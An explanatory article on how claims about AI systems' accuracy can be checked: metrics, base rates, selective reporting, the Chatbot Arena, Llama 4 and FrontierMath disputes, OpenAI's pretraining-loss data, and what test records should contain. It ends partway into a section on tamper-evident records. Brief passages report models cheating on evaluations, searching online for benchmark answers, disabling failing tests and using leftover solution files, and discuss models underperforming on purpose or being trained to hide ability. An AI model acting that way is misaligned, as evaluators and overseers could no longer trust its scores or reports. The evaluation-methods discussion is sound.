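# Measurement data and verifiable evidence for the accuracy of AI systems

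## What does it take to verify a claim about an AI system's accuracy?

An accuracy claim states how often a named AI system is right on a specified task under specified conditions. Most people who rely on such claims took no part in the testing. To check a claim, they need measurement data, which records what the system did on known inputs, in tests or in everyday use, and under what conditions.

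Take a made-up example. A software company advertises a product that is "95% accurate at reading invoices". The product takes in a PDF and returns the supplier's name, the invoice number, the dates and the amounts, ready for the accounts. An outsider who wanted to check the 95% would need to know at least:

- which version of the product the company tested, with which settings and instructions
- which invoices it used, how many, from which suppliers, and who picked them
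- what counted as one answer (a field, a row, a whole invoice) and what counted as right
- where the right answers came from
- who ran the test, and whether the system could have met these invoices before

The advertisement gives none of this, and some of these details can move the figure by twenty points or more.

### What lies behind the number

The test set is the collection of invoices used in the test. Each invoice needs a reference answer, which is the answer counted as correct. A metric is the rule for calculating a score by comparing outputs with reference answers. The test harness is the software that gives the system each invoice, collects the output and scores it. A benchmark is a test set packaged with its reference answers and metric so that many systems can be given the same test.

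Whether an accuracy claim holds can depend on the model's instructions alone. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) tested an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 2,400 synthetic Spanish electricity bills in six layouts. The model scored 78.39% with only a task description and a list of fields, and 97.61% when the instructions also included three worked examples. The two scores are not fully comparable, because they tested the second setup only on the three layouts that had not served as examples. Still, a buyer who gets the model without the examples may get a product that scores about 78%. By contrast, varying the model's randomness across nineteen settings moved the score by only 0.58 points.

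The choice of test documents matters as much. An earlier system for the same family of bills reached a precision of 91.86% on layouts it had seen in training but only 67.20% on a new one. Newer models handle unfamiliar layouts better (Gemini's precision was 95.24% on layouts unlike its examples), but they can do poorly on long documents. In *ExtractBench*, a benchmark of 370 business documents, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than fifty, a difference that a single average would hide. Models of this kind often stop before the end of a long list.

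Then there is the metric. Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues (2025), in *Invoice Information Extraction*, list several ways to score the same invoice: an exact match with the reference answer, a looser match that forgives formatting, a tolerance for amounts and dates, and separate checks on whether the system found every row and put each price in the right one. The percentages from the two benchmarks above are mostly F1 scores, which combine two rates. Precision is the share of the values the system returned that are right. Recall is the share of the values it should have returned that it did return correctly. With $C$ correct values, $M$ returned and $G$ expected,

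$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{M+G}.$$

Suppose an invoice holds 60 values and the system returns 50 of them, 48 correctly. Precision is 96%, recall is 80% and F1 is about 87%. The company could truthfully publish only the precision.

An accuracy rate for invoice extraction can count correct fields or entirely correct invoices, and a clerk who has to fix every mistake cares about the second. If an invoice has 60 fields and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the rest, it gets the entire invoice right less than 5% of the time ($0.95^{60}$). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share of error-free invoices would be higher. But if errors were independent, getting 95% of such invoices entirely right would take about 99.9% accuracy per field. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *ExtractBench Pro* that many extraction systems now score above 95% on the headline metrics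 of most existing benchmarks, yet none of the eighteen configurations they tested got more than 61 of their own 100 documents entirely right. They had made these documents harder until pilot systems failed, so 61% is not an estimate for ordinary invoices, but the result shows why a buyer should ask which of the two rates an advertised figure refers to.

Reference answers need checking too. *ExtractBench* ran several extraction systems on each real document and accepted a value when all of them agreed. A reviewer settled the disagreements that clearer field descriptions could not. For scanned forms, a person checked every field. For very long lists, *ExtractBench* generated the document from data written beforehand, which makes the answers exact. Agreement between systems is the weakest of these methods, because systems can make the same mistake. Even exact answers can include fields that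 the document doesn't show. The answer files for Gómez and Sánchez's bills listed 107 possible fields, but the layouts showed only between 51 and 75 that a system could extract. Without their corrections, a model would have lost marks for not finding fields that were not on the page.

### Why one figure can mislead

If the invoice reader also had to flag fraudulent invoices, and 1% of invoices were fraudulent, a batch of 10,000 would contain 100 frauds. A program that never flagged anything would be right about the other 9,900, so it would be 99% accurate but useless, because it would miss every fraud.

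A program that flags none of 10,000 invoices, 100 of them fraudulent, is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately makes this failure visible. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a system flags, which is 0% for this program. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly does not flag, which is 100%. A system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would catch 90 frauds and wrongly flag 495 honest invoices. It would be right on 9,495 of the 10,000 invoices, so its accuracy would be about 95%, four points below that of the program that flags nothing.

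The reason is that accuracy is a weighted average. If $p$ is the share of positive cases,

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{specificity}.$$

At $p$ = 1%, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. On a test set with equal numbers of frauds and honest invoices, the do-nothing program's accuracy drops to 50% and the useful one scores 92.5%, though neither program has changed. The proportion of frauds also affects how likely a flagged invoice is to be fraudulent. In the batch of 10,000, only 90 of the 585 flagged invoices are frauds, about 15%.

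Test sets often have a different mix of cases from the real world. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, gives the example of brain scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. People seldom have a scan without a reason, so a collection of scans may include many more patients with the disease than healthy people. Readers can't work out the accuracy for their own mix from a single accuracy figure, but they can if the developer reports sensitivity, specificity and the share of positives, as long as the cases themselves are similar.

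### Verification and validation

Even if the company's 95% accuracy figure is true of its test set, a building firm whose suppliers send photographs of handwritten bills may still find the product worthless. Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes whether it meets the user's need. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowing who will use the system and for what.

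ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of checking, uses time to distinguish between verifying and validating a claim. Verification can confirm results already obtained, while validation can confirm claims about an intended future use. An outsider could therefore verify that a system achieved 95% accuracy on a particular set of 2,000 invoices last March. The building firm is concerned with whether the system will achieve 95% on the firm's own invoices next year, and that claim would need validation.

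In practice, the same test can count as either verification or validation. When a test checks whether a model reaches the accuracy a clinician asked for, Adel and colleagues call it validation. Under NIST's wording, the same test would be verification if the clinician had written that accuracy level into a contract. The terms are still unsettled for AI. In August 2026, NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and asked for comments on how to define them.

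### Who holds the evidence and who checks it

The idea of "verifiable claims" about AI goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by people from universities, research institutes and AI companies. AI companies had been publishing ethics principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the companies followed them. The report defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument, and recommended ten measures for making such claims more common, including independent audits, audit trails and secure hardware. It mainly concerned safety, security, fairness and privacy. Accuracy is in some ways easier to verify, because the claim is already a number. Brundage and colleagues also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified.

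*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, describes assurance, which gives people grounds for relying on a system, as a process of making and assessing verifiable claims and communicating them to the people who need them. It distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, since people may trust a bad system or distrust a good one. Evidence is meant to make their trust match the system's trustworthiness. The model is financial audit, where one party answers for the accounts, another examines them and a third relies on the result.

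AI systems usually involve more parties than that. The deployment chain runs from data suppliers to the developer who trains the model, the host who runs it on its servers, the integrator who builds it into a product, the organisation that deploys the product, and the user. For the invoice reader, the integrator might be an accounting-software firm and the user a clerk. Each of them knows something the others don't. NIST points out that a developer understands the model but seldom sees how customers use it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the developer's technical insight. A party in the middle can also change the accuracy without changing the model. When Gómez and Sánchez converted their PDFs to text, the conversion tool lost anything in margins or inside images, so no model could have read it.

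For this reason, *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, says that every party in the chain should provide assurance for its own part. It compares these parties to payroll processors, which supply audited reports to the companies that depend on them.

Who does the checking matters as well. ISO/IEC's vocabulary separates three cases:

- In first-party assessment, the provider of the system checks it.
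- In second-party assessment, somebody with a user's interest does so, such as a buyer or a consumer organisation.
- In third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as first-party. NIST lists government separately because of its role in regulation. The CDEI roadmap argues that first- and second-party assurance will not be enough in many cases, because the business interests of those in the chain give others reason to doubt it.

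### Kinds of backing for a claim

The evidence for an accuracy claim can range from none at all to a cryptographic record of the test. The list below is ordered by how much the reader must trust other people's account of what happened, starting with the most. The order does not reflect the quality of the tests, since even a perfectly documented run on fifty easy invoices is poor evidence for a buyer with difficult ones.

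1. A bare statement. The reader has to trust the company for everything. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought a case in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found 53% on general-purpose writing. On an even mix of human and AI text, tossing a coin would score 50%. The FTC also alleged that the model behind the detector could effectively classify only academic writing, so the advertisement had left out the condition that mattered most.

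2. A documented score. The developer names the version, describes the test set and the metric, and reports the result. Readers can now judge whether the test resembles their own use. They still have to believe that the run went as described, and that the developer did not run ten tests and publish the best.

3. Released item-level records, meaning the input, output and score for every single test question. With these, outsiders can recompute the total, find faulty reference answers, and split the results by layout or length. What they cannot see is whether the outputs really came from the named system, or whether someone removed the bad ones first.

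4. A repeated run. Somebody else puts the same test to the same system. This is worth most where the first tester has a stake: the *ExtractBench* team works for LlamaIndex, whose own product came first on the benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues released the documents and the scoring code, so a competitor can run the test again. Repeats seldom match exactly. Gómez and Sánchez report both 77.99% and 78.39% for Gemini without examples and with randomness turned off, so the parties need to agree beforehand how close is close enough. A repeat also inherits every fault of the original test, including contamination, the presence of test questions in what the model learned from.

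5. An independent test on fresh data. A third party writes or collects new questions and keeps them from the developer. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a programme of this kind, in which developers volunteer their models for tests on unreleased data and the agency publishes the task, metric, score and uncertainty. It began with three tests and the results of one model. Contamination is much less of a worry here. In exchange, outsiders must trust the tester's reference answers, which they cannot inspect while the data stay secret, and must trust that the model the developer submitted is the one it sells.

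6. A cryptographically attested run. Secure hardware signs a record of which code ran on which inputs, or a mathematical proof shows that a particular model produced particular outputs. Nobody has to take the developer's or the tester's word for the run itself. With signed records, some trust moves to the maker of the hardware. And someone still has to vouch for the invoices and the reference answers: if the answer key has the wrong total for an invoice, the attested score will be wrong too.

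## How much can a developer's own accuracy figure show?

Even if the invoice company ran its test carefully and reported the result correctly, its 95% could still mislead a buyer, because the company made several choices that could affect the published figure. It chose the benchmark, and may have preferred one with short, clean documents. It chose the settings, including the instructions, the worked examples and the amount of computing the system could use for each answer. It chose which version of the product to test, which may not be the version on sale. If it ran the test more than once, it also chose which result to publish.

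A company can make these choices honestly, since trying many versions under many settings is how it finds the best one to release. But the highest of many results is a poor guide to what a customer will get, and a reader who sees only that result can't tell how many others there were.

### What picking the best run does to a score

Suppose the company has ten versions of the invoice reader, and each gets 90% of invoices entirely right in the long run. The company tests each version on a separate random sample of 500 invoices. Some samples happen to be easier than others, so the ten scores scatter around 90%, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of about 1.3 points. The company publishes the highest score.

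If the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the highest of $N$ scores will on average be

$$E[\text{highest}] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the true accuracy, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $c_N$ is a number that grows slowly with $N$.

| Versions tested | $c_N$ | Average overstatement if $\sigma$ = 1.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
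| 10 | 1.54 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.9 |

The best of the ten will score 92% on average, two points too high, so the company reports an error rate of 8% when the true rate is 10%. The reported accuracy will almost always be too high. Each version has about an even chance of scoring above 90%, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 99.9%.

The company could accurately report the winning version's name, test set, metric and score but still leave out the number of attempts. A reader who knew there had been ten could subtract about two points from the score.

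Real versions usually differ in quality, which complicates the sum. Suppose the true accuracies of the ten versions also vary, again with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The measured scores then scatter by about 1.8 points ($\sqrt{1.3^2+1.3^2}$), and the best of ten will on average score 2.8 points above the group's true average. Half of that lead is real and half is luck. In general,

$$\text{average overstatement} = c_N\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{luck}}^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{luck}}^2+\sigma_{\text{real}}^2}}.$$

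The company is right to sell the version that scored highest, since it is probably better than most of the others. But the company has to test that version again on new invoices to find out how accurate it is, because half of its lead came from luck and won't recur.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented argument about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Each contest is called a "battle". The operators use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent, to calculate each model's score from the votes. The score measures preference, not accuracy, but selective reporting affects both in the same way. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their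 battles, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers tested many unreleased variants at once under false names, saw the scores privately and published only the score they liked. In battles from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They also counted 16 Meta variants on the Arena's leaderboard for image tasks, bringing Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

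Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. This gives them an interest in the outcome, though the counts don't depend on that interest.

It is less clear how much a provider gains this way. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the best score as the number of variants grew. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. These figures can't both be right, because trying more variants never lowers the expected maximum.

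They also ran a trial on the live site, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated that a provider testing 50 variants gains about 11 points once the model has 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. They denied having a secret policy, pointing to rules published in March 2024, and said that any provider could test as many variants as the system had room for. They also said that the 17-point gap between the identical copies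 was ordinary noise, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

The formula above helps explain the disagreement. Ten variants would yield 100 points only if their scores scattered by about 65 points. The scatter would have to be about 27 points for twenty variants to yield 50, and only about 5 for fifty to yield 11. LMArena's estimate includes only chance variation in the votes, which shrinks as votes accumulate. The simulation seems to include real differences between variants as well, and a provider that picks a better variant deserves that part of its gain. LMArena therefore has the better argument about the size of the distortion.

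Its answer about the identical copies is weaker. The gap between their scores was indeed noise, but a provider benefits from that noise when it enters the same model twice and publishes the higher score. New votes correct the resulting bias only over time, and it is largest just after release, when companies quote their scores in announcements.

LMArena issued a new policy on 27 May 2025. If a provider has tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. The policy also promised a public list of retired models and, from July 2025, the release of all the votes behind the leaderboard, so that others could recalculate it. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit private testing, for instance to three variants at a time. The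 May policy does neither, and providers still get the results of unreleased models privately.

### Llama 4 and the version people could download

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its press release highlighted an Arena score of 1417, which put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to thevergetoday's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta acknowledged in the small print that it had entered an "experimental chat version" that was not available to the public. techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the public version came 32nd when the Arena added it. That was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all rival models from the year before.

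The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that Meta had tuned the experimental version to please voters with detailed, neatly formatted answers. That version dropped from second to fifth when the Arena's optional adjustment for length and formatting was switched on. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only part of the gap between second and 32nd place, although ranks are a crude guide when many models have similar scores.

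In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry had the word "Experimental" in its name. Meta said it experimented with all kinds of versions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read the answers voters had chosen, and said they would change their rules.

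The 1417 was a genuine score. A developer who downloaded Maverick because of it got a different model.

### o3 on FrontierMath

Announced results can rarely be compared with independent ones, because few results are reported by more than one party. One of the better-known cases involves OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said in a livestream that all existing models solved less than 2% of the problems and that o3 could solve over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% on 18 April, according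 to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

Gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes several innocent explanations from Epoch AI. OpenAI might have used more computing, a better scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), or an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the later set of 290 that Epoch AI used. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computing than the one it had tested.

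The change of questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the later set included all 180, those 45 alone would be 15.5% of its 290 problems, well above 10%. So differences in the computing, the scaffold or the model itself probably contributed too.

Gülen (2025) reports that OpenAI's published results from December included a lower-bound score that matches Epoch AI's 10%. People had to look at the whole chart, not just hear "over 25%", to get a fair idea of what the released model would do.

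OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of the benchmark's questions. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI keeps back. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the questions. If OpenAI kept to that agreement, its access did not compromise the score, but outsiders cannot check whether it did. The arrangement also means that the independent tester in this comparison had taken money from the company whose model it was testing.

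The gap was even wider for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% with its own scaffold. In an explanation quoted in the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI again mentioned the scaffold, the computing and the question set, and added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

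### Why developers' results are still worth having

OpenAI's 32% measures what o3-mini can do with its maker's best tools and instructions, and Epoch AI's 11% measures what it does with someone else's. The lower figure is not necessarily closer to the truth, because a tester who doesn't know which ones suit a model can easily measure less than it can do, and the people who built the model usually know best. Epoch AI's figure is more relevant to a customer who can't get OpenAI's scaffold, and OpenAI's is more relevant to someone worried about what the model might be capable of.

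Developers also hold records that nobody else has. They can read complete logs, compare a model with its earlier versions and test it months before release. Independent evaluators sometimes depend on this knowledge. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions that METR put to OpenAI. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its own measurements were not misleading. METR also used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review caught many cases of the model cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

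The checklist answers were still OpenAI's own claims, but they were useful because they were specific and METR could compare them with its own test results. A developer's statement is more useful when it gives the version, the settings and the number of runs, because it is then easier to expose later if it is false. Outsiders noticed the differences in the o3 and Llama 4 cases only because the companies had published enough information for them to do so.

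### Rechecking an inference without checking the numbers

Some results can come only from the developer. For example, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released a record of the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

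Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it gives a probability to each possible next token. The tester looks up the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages over all $n$ tokens:

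$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

A loss of 0.90 means that the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 41% ($e^{-0.90}$). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.5. Lower is better for both. As Raschka notes, both measure prediction rather than success at tasks, so they are not accuracy figures in the ordinary sense, though they have tracked models' perceived performance surprisingly well.

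Pachocki wrote that the record shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on the loss, and stay within them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published METR's analysis of the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, kept out of training. METR fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

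Because the data were public, other people could question the conclusion. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepted the break in the trend but offered a more ordinary explanation. gw suggested that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, and that a model from around March 2026 combined two years of delayed research. If so, the steep line would show OpenAI catching up, which would be a reason for more caution in extending it into the future. gw did not claim to know whether this explanation was true, but thought METR should have considered it.

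Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. The post describes this as possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits its set of held-out text is small. It also raises the concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the total is still 900 but the average rises to 1.00, so the model looks worse even though its predictions are just as good. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

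People outside OpenAI can use the 13 published values to refit METR's lines, move the break or leave out a model, but they can't check whether the values are right. To do that, they would need the models as they stood after pretraining, the held-out code and the details of the calculation, none of which OpenAI has published. If one of the values were wrong, every reanalysis that used it would contain the same error.

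A developer's figure needs more checking if regulation limits how low a model's loss may go, because the developer would then have a reason to make its models look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example: a company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Subtler tricks would be harder to spot. Outsiders would have to rely on the companies' good faith or send in auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test text, which would make companies' figures easier to compare.

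Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the disclosure, noted that laboratories rarely share such data and published Anthropic's own curve. But he objected to basing a limit on the loss, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

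Kaplan's evidence compares the loss with an index of general capability that Anthropic calculates internally. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese technology column, lists the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but their index scores were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Because the index is internal, readers have to trust a developer for these scores too. If the scores are right, a rule against training any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

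## What must a test record contain for others to trace and repeat it?

METR could redraw OpenAI's loss curve but could not check its points, because OpenAI did not publish the records behind them. A complete test record lets an outsider trace a score back to the individual answers that produced it, and repeat the test to see whether a similar score comes out. Tracing requires the answers and the scoring rule, while repeating requires the model, the questions and the settings. If a company publishes all of a model's outputs and then withdraws the model, outsiders can trace the score but can't repeat the test.

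### What goes wrong when an entry is missing

A test record must state the exact version of the model, because one name can cover several versions. If one website lists a score for "GPT-4" and another lists a score for "gpt-4-0613", a dated release, readers can't tell whether both scores are for the same version. A hash of the model's files identifies the version if anyone can download the model, but if it runs on a company's servers, the tester knows only the name the company gives it.

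The record should also name the model's host. The same model can have materially different abilities on different hosts, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Some hosts accept only shorter inputs, and some use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing.

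A test record should contain the questions themselves or a hash of each one, because the test's name doesn't identify them. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, and compared the results with HELM's published records answer by answer. For one test, in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item, the new and published records had no questions in common, although both runs had followed the same recipe. They traced the mismatch to the data-processing software, which had put the rows in a different order.

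The test record should also include who wrote the questions and when, so that readers can judge the risk of contamination and spot outdated answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from ISED, a Canadian government department in the same network, gives the example of a question about who the current prime minister of Canada is.

Nobody can repeat a test properly without the full prompt. In Gómez and Sánchez's invoice tests, three worked examples in the prompt may have added nearly twenty points. The record also needs the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length, at which the harness cuts an answer off. The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a question on each independent attempt, it has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts ($1-0.5^5$), so a score that counts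 any success will be far higher than a score for single attempts. Even complete settings don't guarantee identical outputs. The International Network notes that answers can vary at a temperature of zero, for example because of how hosts batch requests.

Organisations have reported both 63.7% and 48.8% for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. The difference came from the test harness. One harness might compare the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A to D, while another compares the probabilities of the full answers. The scoring rule can have a similar effect. Batzner and colleagues found that two programs calculated the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on the same text as 5.47 and 8.79. The total loss was the same, but one program divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

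When a question has no single right answer, testers often have another AI model, the judge, grade the outputs. The record must then include the judge's version, its instructions and all its grades, along with a sample of outputs that people also graded. The same outputs can get a different score if the developer updates the judge.

Item-level outputs reveal problems that an average hides. Two runs can both score 70% yet differ on as many as 60% of the questions, with one right where the other is wrong. The HELM reruns covered three models. For one of them, Pythia, the published records contained only blank answers on a reasoning test, all scored zero. The new runs produced real answers and a low but non-zero score. Someone who saw only the published zero would have blamed the model, but the fault was in how it was served.

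The record should list every run, including those that crashed and those the tester left out, with the reason. For example, if the test software crashes on long invoices and the tester drops them, the score covers only short ones. The list also shows how many attempts were made, which readers need to know to correct for a company picking its best result. The International Network advises testers to label each run as debugging, development or final, and to note the settings they tried and dropped. It also advises them to tune prompts and settings on one part of the questions and report the score on another, because tuning can fit the quirks of the first part. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

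The record should name who ran the test and who paid for it, because either may have a stake in the result. OpenAI, for example, had a stake when it paid for FrontierMath questions. The record should also give the test date, which matters most for hosted models because a company can change them without changing their names.

For an agent, a system that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a web browser, the record also needs:

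- the tools and the scaffold
- the limits on steps and time
- the budget for computing or money
- a transcript of every action

A failure rate means little without the step limit, because an agent that fails a task after twenty steps might finish it in forty. The record should also name the scaffold, which can change both accuracy and cost. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark for agents, using Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent with both models, but it substantially raised the accuracy of one and lowered that of the other. Transcripts are needed because agents sometimes cheat, and a copied answer gets the same score as one the agent worked out. The International Network lists cases in which models searched for the benchmark's answers online, disabled tests that their code was failing or found solution files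 left in the test environment.

### A short record for a fictional test

Suppose a building firm is thinking of buying the invoice reader. It pays a testing firm to find out whether the product can read the grand total on photographs of bills. The record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Product and model | InvoiceReader 4.2.1, using the model Quillon 2 (release of 14 September 2026) on its developer's servers |
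| Test set | Site Bills 1.3: ten photographed bills that the building firm collected in October 2026; hash of the files |
| Reference answers | Two clerks read each bill separately and settled their disagreements |
| Prompt | "Return the grand total of this bill, including tax." No worked examples |
| Settings | Temperature 0; at most 200 tokens; one attempt per bill; 60-second time limit |
| Harness | BillTest 2.0.4 |
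| Scoring rule | 1 if the output matches the reference answer to the cent, otherwise 0; a missing answer scores 0 |
| Runs | Run 1: debugging, on two other bills, not scored. Run 2: final |
| Tester, payer, date | Halden Testing; the building firm; 3 November 2026 |
| Score | 70% |

The item-level part of the record has one row for each bill:

| Bill | Reference answer | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
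| 1 | 1,240.00 | 1,240.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 386.50 | 386.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 92.15 | 92.15 | 1 |
| 4 | 4,018.00 | 4,081.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 655.20 | 655.20 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,999.99 | 1,999.99 | 1 |
| 7 | 210.00 | none (time limit) | 0 |
| 8 | 73.40 | 73.40 | 1 |
| 9 | 528.00 | 440.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 310.75 | 310.75 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 7, and 7 out of 10 is the reported 70%. A reader can question the three zeros. The product ran out of time on bill 7. If the tester had dropped that bill as a technical failure, the score would be 7 out of 9, or 78%. On bill 9, the product returned the total before a 20% tax. This is an error because the prompt asked for the total including tax. If the prompt had asked only for "the total", the tester might have accepted the answer and reported 80%. With both changes, the score would be 8 out of 9, or 89%.

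The same ten outputs could therefore support any of four scores, so a reader needs the scoring rule and the rows to see why the tester chose 70%. For bill 4, the reader also needs the photograph to check whether the clerks or the product swapped two digits.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Someone could alter this record after publication, for instance by changing the score for bill 7 from 0 to 1. A record is tamper-evident if others can detect such a change.

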